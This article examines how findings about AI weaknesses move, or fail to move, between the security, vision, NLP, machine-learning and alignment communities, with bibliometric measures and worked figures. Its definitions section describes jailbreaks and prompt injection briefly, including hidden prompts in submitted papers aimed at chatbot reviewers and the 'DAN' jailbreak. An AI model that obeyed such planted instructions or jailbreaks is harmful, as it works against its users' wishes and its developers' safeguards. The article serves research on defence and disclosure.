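# How findings about AI vulnerabilities spread or stall across research communities

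## Who finds weaknesses in AI systems, and where do they publish?

A vulnerability finding is a published or reported result that shows how someone can deliberately make an AI system fail. For example, changing a few pixels can fool a program that recognises objects in photographs, and a carefully worded request can get a chatbot to answer a question its makers trained it to refuse. These findings come from researchers in computer security, computer vision, multimedia, natural language processing and general machine learning. They also come from AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend, and from hobbyists and commercial testers. These groups publish in different places. A developer (a company or group that trains and releases AI models) can only repair a weakness it has heard about, so it matters where a finding first appears and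 who looks there.

### Four basic terms

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to an official vocabulary for attacks on AI systems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it as a taxonomy and glossary.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, gives the usual example of a cat photograph that a model labels a dog after small, nearly invisible changes to a few pixels. The alteration can also be physical, as with the stop signs Vassilev and colleagues mention, which vision systems misclassified as speed-limit signs.

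Adversarial robustness is how well a model keeps behaving correctly when someone chooses inputs to make it fail. A classifier that correctly labels 90 of 100 doctored cat photographs is more robust than one that correctly labels 30, at least to that kind of doctoring.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give an answer its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a quiz chatbot trained never to reveal an answer early might do so when a player asks for it as a line in a story. A model can behave well when people ask plainly and still be vulnerable to jailbreaks. For that reason, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a standard test from the industry consortium MLCommons, treats ordinary safety and resistance to jailbreaks as related but separate properties.

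Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that a model reads, so that the model follows them against its user's wishes. A real and fairly harmless case occurs in academic publishing, where some reviewers hand papers to a chatbot and some authors have tried to exploit this by planting text that tells the chatbot to review the paper favorably. ACM Multimedia's *Call for Technical Papers* for 2026 lists such a prompt, hidden or not, among the grounds for rejecting a paper without review.

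Jailbreaks and prompt injections overlap, and researchers do not all distinguish them in the same way. In their survey of attacks on AI agents, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) count an injection as a jailbreak only if it gets past an explicit safety policy.

### The communities and what they reward

Computer security researchers publish mainly at four conferences: USENIX Security, IEEE S&P, ACM CCS and NDSS. These conferences favor papers that present a convincing attacker. For its 2027 symposium, USENIX wants every paper on machine learning security to include a threat model stating who the attacker is, which parts of the system are exposed, and how general and practical the attack would be. Its list of suitable topics includes jailbreaks and prompt injection. Studies of how a model performs on noisy data are out of scope because they involve no attacker.

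Surveys in this community cite more attack papers than defence papers. Zhang sorted the works cited in 16 SoKs ("systematization of knowledge" papers, the security field's form of critical survey) into 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers. The ratio of attack to defence papers was 3.5 among those from USENIX Security, 3.0 for IEEE S&P, 2.3 for NDSS and just under 2 for CCS.

In computer vision, whose main conferences are CVPR, ICCV and ECCV, researchers reward methods that beat earlier ones on shared sets of images, and an attack that fools more models can be such a method. Among the papers cited in 16 security surveys, attacks outnumber defences even more heavily here, by 4.6 to 1 at CVPR, 10 to 1 at ICCV and 17 to 1 at ECCV. Zhang attributes this to the long influence of adversarial examples, which became a standard way to expose brittle models while defences struggled to earn lasting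 trust. These ratios may not represent the conferences as a whole, because the surveys cite only a small part of what the conferences published. One survey, which covers attacks made without access to a model's inner workings, cites about 34 attack papers for every defence paper and may account for a good part of the vision ratios.

NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the big general machine-learning conferences, reward methods and explanations that hold across many tasks. In Zhang's sample, they have slightly more defence papers than attack papers, with between 0.8 and 0.95 attack papers per defence paper. ACL and EMNLP are the main venues for natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. They reward datasets, measurements and methods that advance work on language. Research on jailbreaks fits in easily there because most jailbreaks are text.

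The multimedia community meets at ACM Multimedia and rewards work that combines several media, such as images with sound or text. The organisers say they want to distinguish the conference from NeurIPS, CVPR and ECCV. Security is a small part of the programme. The word appears under only one of the 16 topics in ACM Multimedia's *Topics of Interest* (2025), "Responsible Multimedia", alongside privacy and fairness. A 2026 competition in ACM Multimedia's *Grand Challenges* also involves security, combining forensic analysis of doctored images of text with the creation of better fakes.

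Alignment researchers reward arguments and experiments that bear on how more capable systems might go wrong, and much of their work never goes to a conference. It appears in company reports, on arXiv (a site where researchers post papers before peer review), on the discussion site LessWrong and on its smaller sister site, the Alignment Forum. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* notes that AI safety has no authoritative journal and no single category in the main research repositories. Forum staff have described the Alignment Forum as meant to be a "very high signal-to-noise place", according to a comment under *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*. According to a version of the forum's *Welcome and FAQ* from about 2021, 50 to 100 people could post there without review, and everyone else was directed to LessWrong first.

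That selectiveness means missing a good deal of relevant work published elsewhere. *You should go to ML conferences*, a LessWrong post, offers a personal guess that the conferences have two to three times as much relevant work as a reader gets from LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Safety researchers may also see jailbreaks as outside their field. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025), a map of the field from within the safety community, puts jailbreaks and prompt injection under security, on a separate branch from alignment.

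Some people who find weaknesses in AI systems don't write papers. The *‘adversarial examples’ directory* kept by the pseudonymous writer Gwern lists a 2026 finding by someone called megasilverfist alongside academic work. Megasilverfist used a prompt injection in Google Translate to bring out the behaviour of the general language model underneath. Such findings can spread widely. SecurityWeek quoted the security researcher Joseph Thacker, who noted that a NIST report on attacks cites "DAN" (for "Do Anything Now"), a jailbreak that chatbot users had passed around online. Some firms sell red teaming, which is structured testing, often with an attacker's methods, to find a system's flaws. Their reports often go only to the client. The evidence on both hobbyists and firms consists of single cases, and nobody seems to know how much they find.

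### How much the conferences publish

Among counts of academic papers, *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (July 2026) covers the longest period. It used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted by ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and by NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025, based on their titles and abstracts. The model classified 2,328 of them, or 4.2%, as AI safety papers.

| Year | Safety's share | Papers classed as safety |
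|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 of 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 of 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 of 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 of 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 of 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 of 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 of 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 of 11,979 |

About a third of the safety papers deal with attacks and defences: 298 on adversarial robustness, 286 on red-teaming and 199 on safeguards. Adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, overtook it in 2023.

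A further search looked for known safety organisations, training programmes and funders in the safety papers' author affiliations and acknowledgments. It found at least one in 5 of the 9 papers from 2019, and in 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose full text was available (another 45 were unavailable). Papers with no visible tie to these groups account for 800 of the 945-paper rise in the yearly number searched. The search missed an estimated 10% of affiliations, which is too few to change this result. Most of the people now publishing on AI safety at these conferences are therefore newcomers or outsiders to the older safety community, and they probably have less reason to read the websites where that community talks.

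The count excludes security, vision, multimedia and NLP conferences, as well as workshops, preprints, company reports and blog posts. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) covers some of the missing NLP conferences. It used a similar method on 69,290 papers from 2020 to 2025 at ten conferences, including the NLP conferences ACL, EMNLP and NAACL. The share of papers on safety rose there too, from 0.5% to 6.4%.

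The two counts show the same trend but a different mix of topics. Silva has 422 papers on red-teaming and only 127 on adversarial robustness, while the July count has nearly equal numbers of each. The years and venues differ somewhat, but much of the gap probably comes from how each classifier separates the two topics. Silva also classes work on the robustness of narrow vision models as "reliability" rather than safety. Such choices can greatly change what counts as safety research. Silva looked up 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller (2025) had classed as safety in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, their study of how far the two fields have drifted apart. Only 27% of them fell in Silva's safety class.

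Preprints give a sense of how much work is not covered above. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini kept a list of adversarial-example papers on arXiv, which had 13,697 entries when it stopped in September 2025. Waseda University has continued the list, as announced in its *New pages*, using a classifier trained on Carlini's entries to pick out new papers every week. It had added 2,806 by 1 September 2026. The classifier's cut-off is loose and lets in a few unrelated papers, including one on detecting database attacks in web traffic. Even so, the combined list has about twenty times as many entries as the July count has for robustness, red-teaming and safeguards together.

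### From finding to fix

No published study appears to follow jailbreak findings from paper to product, so one has to piece the route together from separate documents. Roughly, a finding goes from a preprint to a conference, gathers citations, enters a survey or benchmark, becomes part of a developer's tests and leads to a fix. Many findings skip steps, and a finding can stop at any step.

A finding can stall at the preprint stage because nobody notices it. Waseda's list has 226 entries for August 2026 alone. Conference reviewers may reject a paper for reasons that have little to do with whether the weakness is real. USENIX wants papers to involve an attacker, and ACM Multimedia prefers work that involves more than one medium. ACM Multimedia also discourages authors from citing papers that exist only on sites such as arXiv, where alignment researchers put much of their work.

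Surveys and benchmarks matter because people can use them instead of reading the original work. Mia and colleagues searched Google Scholar, arXiv, the peer-review site OpenReview and the libraries of three scholarly societies, and followed citations backwards and forwards from important papers. They found 271 candidate attack studies or methods, which came to 116 distinct attacks after they removed duplicates and work outside their scope. Their search would have found a jailbreak described only in a blog post mainly if some paper had cited it. A benchmark covers even less, because it turns a selection of attacks into a repeatable test. The earlier version 0.5 of the MLCommons benchmark tested a system with ordinary safety prompts, tested it again under attack, and reported the drop in safety as a "Resilience Gap", which isn't affected by attacks the benchmark's makers left out.

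Researchers can also report weaknesses directly to AI companies. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), the team behind JailbreakBench, an open benchmark for jailbreaks and defences, sent its attack prompts and results to leading AI companies before publishing. A developer that receives such a report still has to reproduce the attack on its current models and decide whether to act, for instance by training the model further on examples of the jailbreak. It may decide not to act because it judges the weakness too minor, or because a fix would reduce the model's ordinary usefulness too much. It may also fix the problem without saying so. Companies have little reason to describe their defences publicly, as Zhang observes, so outsiders cannot easily learn whether a finding was used.

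## How can the spread of a finding be measured?

When a finding passes from one research community to another, people in the second community usually cite the paper that reported it, write papers with its authors or start using its terms. Bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, counts these citations, collaborations and shared terms. The counts are easy to misread, partly because a citation can mean many things and partly because a large field would cite itself a lot even if its members picked papers at random.

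### What each measure counts

Direct citation is the most obvious measure. For example, one can collect the computer vision papers that report attacks and count how often alignment papers cite them. Each citation shows who drew on whose work and when.

A fair measure of how isolated research communities are has to sort papers by something other than their citations to one another, such as venue or the authors' employers. Clusters built from citations are bound to appear isolated, because papers are grouped together for citing one another. CSET's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, a brief from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, used a "Map of Science" that groups papers this way, according to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Such clusters are still useful for finding work on a topic.

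Co-citation is the number of later papers that cite two given papers together. If 12 papers cite both an attack on image classifiers and a jailbreak, their authors presumably saw some connection between the two. But one survey with 100 references creates 4,950 co-cited pairs, including many that the survey never compares. Co-citations also take years to build up.

Bibliographic coupling is the number of references that two papers share. It can be counted as soon as both papers are published, and it stays the same because their reference lists don't change. If a vision team and an alignment team cite the same early work on adversarial examples, their papers are coupled even if the teams have never heard of each other. Coupling is therefore useful for finding groups that ought to be in touch, but it is weak evidence that they are already in contact.

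Co-authorship shows contact between people. Roytburg and Miller chose it for their study of safety and ethics research because they considered writing a paper together a clearer sign of engagement than a citation. *What holds AI safety together?*, a co-authorship network built from 200 papers, also left citations out. Co-author Anna Thieser explained that the team could find no convincing way to adjust for a paper's age in a fast-moving field of posts and preprints, and that citations are much more ambiguous in meaning. A commenter, josh l, thought 200 papers was too narrow a base. One of the included papers, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", has about 5,000 citing papers on Google Scholar.

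Co-authorship is an imperfect measure of spread because researchers can read another community's work for years without joining a project there, and those who do collaborate may be working on something unrelated to the finding. Roytburg and Miller accept that their figures describe social and institutional separation, and that ideas may still pass between the groups.

Shared vocabulary can reveal a common interest where there are no citations or joint papers. It is a poor measure when a term is too widely used or has two meanings. CSET left "distributional shift" (a change between the data a model learned from and the data it is later used on) out of its search terms because researchers in many areas of machine learning use it. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a study of safety tests for language models, screened out papers that matched its keywords by accident,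 such as those about "iOS jailbreak". Searches also miss relevant work when researchers use different words for similar things. For example, a search for "jailbreak" will miss a vision paper about "adversarial examples", even if its method is relevant.

Citation lag is the time between a paper's first public version and its first citation by a given community. An average lag can make findings seem to spread quickly even when most don't, because it leaves out papers the community never cited. If alignment researchers cite two of ten attack papers after six months each and never cite the other eight, the average lag is six months.

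### Allowing for chance

Homophily is the share of links in a network that join members of the same group. Suppose that 70% of the authors in a network belong to one group and 30% to another. If links form at random, the chance that both ends of a link fall in the larger group is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and the chance that both fall in the smaller group is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so 58% of links would fall within a group. The baseline for an observed figure of 83% is therefore 58% rather than zero. The observed figure lies about 60% of the way from that baseline to complete separation (100%).

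Roytburg and Miller observed 83% homophily among safety and ethics researchers. About 27% of the authors in their network wrote only on safety, 22% only on ethics and 51% on a mixture. Treating the mixed authors as a third group gives an expected homophily of 38%, while leaving them out gives about 51%. Roytburg and Miller compared their network with shuffled versions of it instead of relying on a formula. In one test, they kept every link and reassigned the group labels at random 1,000 times. In another, they kept each author's number of links but changed whom they were linked to. Both tests allow for very prolific authors, whose many links can distort a simple calculation.

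For citations, the equivalent tool is the cross-citation ratio, which is the share of one community's references that go to a second community, divided by the second community's share of the eligible papers. In an invented example, alignment papers contain 600 references to attack papers, and 60 of these (10%) go to papers from vision venues. Vision venues published 30% of the attack papers that alignment researchers could have cited. The ratio is 10% / 30% = 0.33, so attack papers from vision venues get a third of the citations they would get if alignment researchers picked attack papers at random.

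Now suppose that another 40 of the 600 references cite arXiv versions of vision papers, which the database had filed under arXiv. Counting them as vision papers raises the share to 100 out of 600, or 16.7%, and the ratio to 16.7% / 30% = 0.56. This correction removes a third of the apparent shortfall, even though the researchers' behaviour is the same.

*How Does Research Evolve?* (Muntakim, Khan and colleagues, 2026) analysed citations among 32,559 papers published between 2015 and 2024 at eight NLP venues, four vision venues and NeurIPS, which represented machine learning in general. Reference lists were available for about two thirds of these papers and contained 138,049 citations to other papers in the collection. The study then divided the observed number of citations between each pair of communities by the number expected if authors chose their citations at random.

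In 2022–2024, each community cited itself about twice as much as expected. NLP papers cited vision papers at only 0.06 of the expected rate, and vision papers cited NLP papers at 0.11. NeurIPS papers cited NLP papers at 0.38 and vision papers at 0.65, while vision papers cited NeurIPS papers slightly more than expected, at 1.12. According to the paper's conclusion, all six cross-community pairs fall below the baseline, but that is true only in a second network, which the team built largely from similarities between papers' texts. In that network, the link from NeurIPS to NLP was 0.19, half its strength in real citations. In that case, at least, judging by text alone would have made the two communities look further apart than they are.

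The collection contains no security conferences and isn't limited to attacks, so these ratios are only indirect evidence about vulnerability findings. They do show that the measured spread can depend on direction, since vision researchers draw on NeurIPS papers more readily than NeurIPS researchers draw on vision papers.

Raw citation totals are hard to interpret without a count of the papers that could have been cited. The 16 security surveys that Zhang examined cite 332 attack papers from AI venues, including the vision conferences, and 189 from security venues. The higher total for AI venues may reflect openness to outside work, or just a much larger number of attack papers published at those venues.

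One also has to recalculate the expected share for each year, because the fields change. Silva found that interpretability fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025, while robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling together rose from 18% to 60%. A safety researcher in 2025 was therefore much more likely to work on a topic to which attack papers were relevant. Citations to vision attacks could rise sharply over that period even if researchers were no more open-minded than before.

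### How NLP turned inward

The fullest study of one field's links with others, *We are Who We Cite* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2023), analysed about 77,000 NLP papers from the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive. It followed 3.1 million citations from these papers and 1.8 million to them. For this it used the database Semantic Scholar, whose software assigns each paper to one or more of 23 broad fields with 86% accuracy.

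To express diversity as one number, they proposed the Citation Field Diversity Index, or CFDI:

CFDI = 1 − Σ p_f²

Here p_f is the share of citations that go to field f, and Σ means adding up the squares for all 23 fields. The squares are used as in the homophily example. Their sum is the chance that two citations picked at random go to the same field, so the index is the chance that they go to different fields. If every citation goes to one field, the index is 0. If 80% go to one field and 20% to another, it is 1 − (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.32. An even spread over all 23 fields would give 0.96.

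According to the paper's abstract, NLP's index fell from 0.58 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2022, its lowest value ever. This appears to be the index for incoming citations, which measures the range of fields that cite NLP, because the body of the paper reports that index falling from 0.59 in 1980 to 0.42 in 2010 and then to 0.31. For outgoing citations, which are better evidence of what NLP researchers read, the paper reports a fall of 0.18, or about 30%, between 1980 and 2020, while the average for all 23 fields rose by 0.08.

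The exact values for outgoing citations don't seem to fit together. If a fall of 0.18 amounts to 30%, the index would have been about 0.42 in 2020. But computer science received 83% of NLP's citations that year, up from 54% in 1990, and a field that sends 83% of its citations to one field can't score above 0.31. Either way, NLP's citations became more concentrated. Citations to other NLP papers also rose from 5% of the total in 1980 to 20% in 2000 and 40% in 2020.

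Some of this probably comes from growth. NLP was tiny in 1980, so its researchers had few NLP papers to cite. By 2022, NLP papers cited other NLP papers about as much as papers in the average field cite their own field. NLP's dependence on computer science is much more unusual. Wahle and colleagues compared the share of NLP's citations going to each field with the average share from all fields. NLP's share going to computer science was 73.9 percentage points above average, while computer science's own share was only 32.6 points above. NLP's share going to psychology was 5 points below average, even though psychology is among the fields outside computer science that it cites most.

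The study can't show whether attacks spread between communities, because most of the relevant work counts as computer science. An NLP paper that cited only security and vision papers would score 0 if the database classified them all as computer science. The formula would work just as well with research communities instead of the 23 fields, although nobody seems to have used it that way for vulnerability findings.

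The narrowing of citations in NLP shouldn't be taken as typical of AI research. *Citation Amnesia* (2024), a follow-up by the same group, again describes NLP as citing a narrower range of fields, and also a narrower range of past years. But *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) found that the diversity of citations in five AI subfields was largely unchanged over time. It measured diversity with Shannon entropy, which, like the CFDI, is higher when citations are spread more evenly. Machine learning had the most diverse references, with an average entropy of about 1.9, against roughly 1.5 for the others.

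### How the choice of database shapes the result

All these measures depend on which papers are in the database. For example, Singh and Gupta (2026), in *Security Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, searched Scopus and Web of Science, two large commercial indexes of academic publications, for work from 2021 to 2025. They found 475 records, or 410 after removing duplicates.

The search included a paper only if it mentioned language models, one of a list of attacks such as "jailbreak" or "prompt injection", and either "security" or "vulnerability". An alignment paper about jailbreaks that used the word "safety" but neither of those last two terms would have been excluded. The search also left out work that appeared only on arXiv, in the library of the computing society ACM or in company reports. As a result, much of what alignment researchers write could not be included.

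The list of leading sources reflects these choices. Lecture Notes in Computer Science, a book series that publishes the proceedings of many conferences, comes first with 34 papers, followed by the ACL proceedings with 24. NeurIPS, AAAI and the journal IEEE Access have 10 each. None of the four main security conferences is among the eight largest sources. The topics that USENIX invites for its conference show that security researchers are interested in language models, but someone who relied only on this list might conclude that they have little interest.

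Other ways of collecting papers give very different totals. Chu and colleagues found nearly 50,000 papers on language-model safety in Semantic Scholar from the two years after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. That subject is much wider, which explains part of the difference. In four reading lists kept by researchers on the code-sharing site GitHub, they found 246 papers on jailbreaks and 33 on prompt injection from the same two years, excluding surveys and benchmarks. These lists have their own bias towards work that is already well known to the people who keep them.

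Singh and Gupta could not study co-citation because their merged data had no reference lists, so they looked at which keywords appear together. Terms for attacks through prompts formed one group and terms for privacy attacks another, with fairly weak links between them. They take this as a sign of a divided literature, and they may be right, but a researcher may also follow both subjects and write about them in separate papers.

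The age of the papers matters too. The average paper in their collection was about four months old, which is hardly enough time for another researcher to read it, write something and get it published. Zhang warns of a similar effect in surveys, where the number of cited papers drops after 2022, most likely because surveys take a long time to write and review.

### Connections that nobody makes, and papers that wake up late

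Knowledge can fail to spread even when nobody has ignored it. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson described what he called "undiscovered public knowledge". Two published findings can together answer a question, but nobody notices because different people read them. Swanson's best-known example concerned Raynaud's syndrome, a condition in which poor circulation makes the fingers cold and pale. Some medical papers reported that fish oil makes blood flow more easily, and others reported that people with Raynaud's tend to have unusually thick blood. Swanson put the two findings together and suggested fish oil as a treatment.

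An AI vulnerability could stay hidden in the same way. One paper might show how to fool a certain image-recognition component, and another might mention that a popular chatbot uses that component. Anyone who read both would suspect that the chatbot is vulnerable too. But if neither paper cites the other, a citation count cannot distinguish them from two unrelated papers. Researchers could find possible connections by looking for groups of papers that share terms or references but do not cite each other, then asking an expert whether the connections make sense.

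Other findings get noticed only after many years. Anthony van Raan, who studies citations, called such papers "sleeping beauties" in 2004. Qing Ke and colleagues later proposed a way to measure how strongly a paper fits this pattern. They draw a straight line from the paper's citation count in its first year to its count in its most-cited year. For each year in between, they subtract the actual count from the line's value, divide the difference by the actual count (or by 1 if there were no citations), and add up the results. A high total means the paper was cited little for a long time and then suddenly much more.

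Sleeping beauties are a problem for any study with a fixed time limit, because a paper that looks forgotten after two years may be famous after ten. But for a weakness in a product people already use, recognition after ten years is not much of a success. It makes sense to report early and eventual results separately.

### Why a citation is neither reading nor use

An author can cite a paper after reading only its abstract, or copy the reference from somebody else's list. Many citations serve to show that related work exists. Sudharsan, Leto and Pacheco (2026), in *How Do We Engage with Other Disciplines?*, tried to measure how much engagement citations reflect, using 2,031 papers on the border between NLP and social science.

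The team first sorted a sample of citations by hand according to purpose, such as supporting a claim, defining a term or using a method. Two researchers also rated how deeply papers engaged with 100 of the works they cited, on a scale from 1 to 5. The team used these examples to build a model that estimates engagement from the purpose of each mention and the part of the paper it appears in. They applied it to 34,956 pairs of a paper and a work it cites. The model rated 64.1% of the pairs at the lowest level and only 2.4% at the top two levels combined.

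The model matched the researchers' exact rating only 56% of the time and was off by about half a point on average. The result also comes from a single area far from AI security. Still, the difference is so large that moderate errors would hardly change the overall conclusion.

In the sample sorted by hand, authors directly used the method or tool they cited in 21% of citations within computer science and linguistics, but in only 13% of citations to other disciplines, which more often backed up a claim or defined a term. If attack papers follow the same pattern, citation counts could overstate how far an attack has spread, because an alignment paper might cite a vision attack to show that neural networks are fragile without ever trying it on a language model.

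A finding can also spread without citations to the original paper. A tester at an AI company may read about an attack, add it to an internal test and never publish anything. Another researcher may learn of the attack from a survey and cite only the survey. Counting the alignment papers that cite a survey mentioning the attack can catch this second case, but it will overcount, because few people read every part of a survey.

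Chu and colleagues faced the same difficulty with benchmarks. There is no central record of who runs a given benchmark, so they used citations and GitHub stars (a sort of bookmark for software) as stand-ins. Citations per day correlated only moderately with stars per day (0.47). They correlated more strongly (0.71) with the h-index of the most prominent author. An author with an h-index of 40 has 40 papers with at least 40 citations each. A finding by unknown authors could therefore fail to spread for reasons unrelated to its field, though the correlation doesn't prove that fame brings citations, since well-known researchers may also do better work.

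### A study that would answer the question directly

The citation ratios that Muntakim and colleagues calculated for NLP, vision and NeurIPS are the closest thing so far to a direct study of how vulnerability findings spread. A fuller study could follow findings from the communities where they first appear to other communities and to developers, and most of the parts it would need already exist.

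It would start with a list of attack papers from each community, dated by their first public version. The adversarial-example list that Carlini began and Waseda University continues could supply many of them. The next step would be to merge preprints with the conference versions of the same papers, to avoid the error in the invented example above. Zhang merged duplicates by comparing titles, ignoring capitalization, punctuation and extra spaces. That is a good start, but it fails when authors change a title before publication, so one should compare authors and abstracts too.

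The next step is to decide which community each citation comes from. Sorting by publication venue works reasonably well for security, vision and NLP, but not for alignment, where so much of the work appears in forum posts and company reports. It would be better to classify alignment work by its authors and their employers, and to collect references from posts as well as papers. Citations by a finding's own authors need separate treatment. If a vision researcher joins an alignment team and cites their own earlier attack, the finding has spread because the researcher moved, not through the literature.

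Each attack paper also needs a control, a similar paper for comparison. Chu and colleagues compared 31 benchmarks with 382 other papers on the same three topics. They first looked for controls with a search engine, but a search for "hallucination", the tendency of language models to make things up, returned about 37,100 papers, most of which only mentioned the subject in passing. They used the four GitHub reading lists instead. They checked that these lists also contained all 31 benchmarks, so any bias in the lists affects both groups.

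For a vision attack, a good control would be an attack published at a general machine-learning conference in the same few months, with similarly prominent authors and equally usable code. Usable code matters because, in the same study, benchmarks with working code had more citations per day than those with no accessible code. Papers should not be matched by total citations, because these are partly the outcome to be explained.

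The main outcome would be the share of papers that each of the other communities cites within 24 months. Suppose, in another invented example, that alignment researchers cite 30 of 200 vision attacks (15%) and 60 of the 200 controls (30%). If the two sets of attacks were equally relevant to language models, it would be reasonable to say that coming from a vision conference roughly halves an attack's chance of being cited by alignment researchers. Experts would have to judge relevance without knowing where each paper had appeared.

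Measurements of spread need to account for recent papers having had less time to be cited. In December 2026, a paper from December 2025 has had only 12 months of its 24-month window. Counting it as uncited would make spread seem to slow down in the latest years. Such papers can be left out, but survival analysis, a method from medical statistics, makes better use of them. For each month after publication, researchers take the papers that have been out at least that long and are still uncited by the community in question, and calculate what fraction get their first citation from it that month. A recent paper is included only for the months it has been out.

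Finally, the study would need to measure outcomes other than citation, such as whether an attack appears in a later benchmark or in a system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and known risks. Fixes are the hardest to trace. Researchers could run an old attack on successive versions of a model and note when it stops working, but they would not know whether the developer had read the paper, found the weakness independently or removed it by accident. Dated correspondence with the developer, or interviews with the people who made the change, could settle some cases.

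## How separate are the research communities?

Nobody has measured how separate the researchers who attack AI systems are from those who study alignment. But several teams have compared AI safety with AI ethics, the study of harms such as discrimination, surveillance and decisions nobody is accountable for, and others have mapped the subfields of AI safety. These studies give indirect evidence about how vulnerability findings spread, and their value depends heavily on how each team classified research on attacks.

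### Who writes with whom

The largest study of collaboration is Roytburg and Miller's comparison of safety and ethics research. They started with 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conferences: four in general machine learning, five in NLP, and three devoted to ethics or to secure and trustworthy machine learning. They narrowed these to 11,831 with a keyword search, then used a language model to remove off-topic papers, which left 6,442. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords, and 609 matched both.

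The papers had 20,690 authors, but the network includes only the 4,564 who wrote at least two of them, so the results don't cover newcomers. Homophily among these 4,564 authors is 83.1%. Tests against shuffled networks ruled out coincidence, but Roytburg and Miller published only the probabilities from those tests, not the homophily of the shuffled networks.

Roytburg and Miller's other figures show that the right baseline is about 51%, rather than 38%, the other rough estimate in the previous section. Among safety researchers, 73.5% of links go to other safety researchers, and among ethics researchers, 68.2% go to other ethics researchers. So for every 100 links between the groups, there are about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics. That puts 491 of 591 links within a group, or 83.1%, which is exactly the published figure. The figures match only if the calculation has two groups, so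 Roytburg and Miller must have either left out the researchers with a mixed record, about half the network, or assigned each of them to a side. Either way, there is no third group, which the 38% baseline assumes.

The large gap between 51% and 83% is good evidence that specialists in safety and ethics seldom write together. But if the calculation leaves out the mixed authors, it misses the people most likely to carry a finding from one field to the other.

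The papers look less divided than their authors. Roytburg and Miller built a second network in which two papers are linked if they share an author. Its homophily is 71.2%, against a baseline of about 50%. Safety papers in this network have slightly more links to ethics papers than to other safety papers. Their explanation is that a few people publish in both fields, and each of them links many papers.

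This reliance on a few people is the study's other well-known result. According to the abstract, including in the version Roytburg and Miller published in July 2026, 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields. But the underlying table ranks authors, not papers. Roytburg and Miller found the shortest chains of co-authors joining safety researchers to ethics researchers, then counted how many pass through the authors with the most links.

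| Share of chains passing through | Real network | Group labels shuffled | Links rewired |
|---|---|---|---|
| The top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| The top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |

The middle column shows the results after shuffling the labels, which removes any divide between safety and ethics. The top 5% of authors still carry 86.4% of the chains, so nearly all of the concentration comes from very prolific collaborators, whom most fields have. Roytburg and Miller also call the connection fragile because the share carried by the top 1% drops to zero once they remove the 100 best-connected authors, but it drops to zero in both kinds of shuffled network too.

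Differences in co-authorship distance are fairly small. Of pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher, 16.9% are connected by a chain of at most five co-author links, compared with 21.5% when the researchers' group labels are shuffled. The share is even lower for pairs of ethics researchers, at 15.0%. At seven links, the difference between cross-group and same-group pairs is too small to distinguish from chance.

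Separate conferences can't be the main reason for the split, because the two groups largely publish in the same proceedings. In Silva's count, 97.1% of safety papers and 65.8% of ethics papers appeared at machine-learning and NLP conferences. The groups still choose different collaborators. Their vocabulary also differs: safety abstracts tend to describe what a model does, with words such as "attacks" and "jailbreak", while ethics abstracts describe who is affected. Only 8.8% of safety papers used any ethics vocabulary. Presenting attack papers at conferences that alignment researchers attend may therefore spread findings less than one would hope.

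Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, wrongly cite Roytburg and Miller's study as evidence of "citation homophily", the tendency of safety and ethics papers to cite mostly their own side. Roytburg and Miller counted joint papers, not citations.

### Where research on attacks ends up

The study can't show a gap between attack research and alignment because it counts both as safety. The safety half of Roytburg and Miller's published keyword list includes "jailbreaking", "prompt injection", "red teaming", "adversarial testing" and "AI robustness". Their instructions to the language model also put robustness under safety, and told it to reject papers about protecting systems from traditional cybersecurity threats. If a jailbreak expert writes a paper with an alignment theorist, the study counts their link as one within safety, so the 83.1% figure would not reveal a complete absence of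 such collaborations.

The study also included no general security, vision or multimedia conferences. The closest was SaTML, a small conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, which contributed 112 papers. Counting robustness as safety is a defensible choice, and it is one reason so few of these papers fell in the narrower safety class that Silva used.

Some other teams used software to group papers or terms instead of starting with a definition, and their maps do show attack research as a separate area. The oldest map is from February 2022, when CSET looked for safety research among clusters of papers that cite one another. It found eight clusters with 15,197 papers in total. The largest had 4,406 papers, almost all about creating adversarial examples or defending against them. Two smaller clusters mixed adversarial examples with topics such as poisoned training data and software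 testing. Three others included work on how AI systems can learn what people want, mostly alongside robotics.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper that set much of the alignment field's technical agenda, was in none of the eight clusters. CSET found it in a ninth cluster of 1,268 papers on the future of AI, where the most-cited work was Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*. Its absence from the eight is striking because one of the paper's five problems is robustness to data that differ from a system's training data. So by 2022, the best-known agenda for alignment and most of the work on adversarial examples had gathered different sets of citations.

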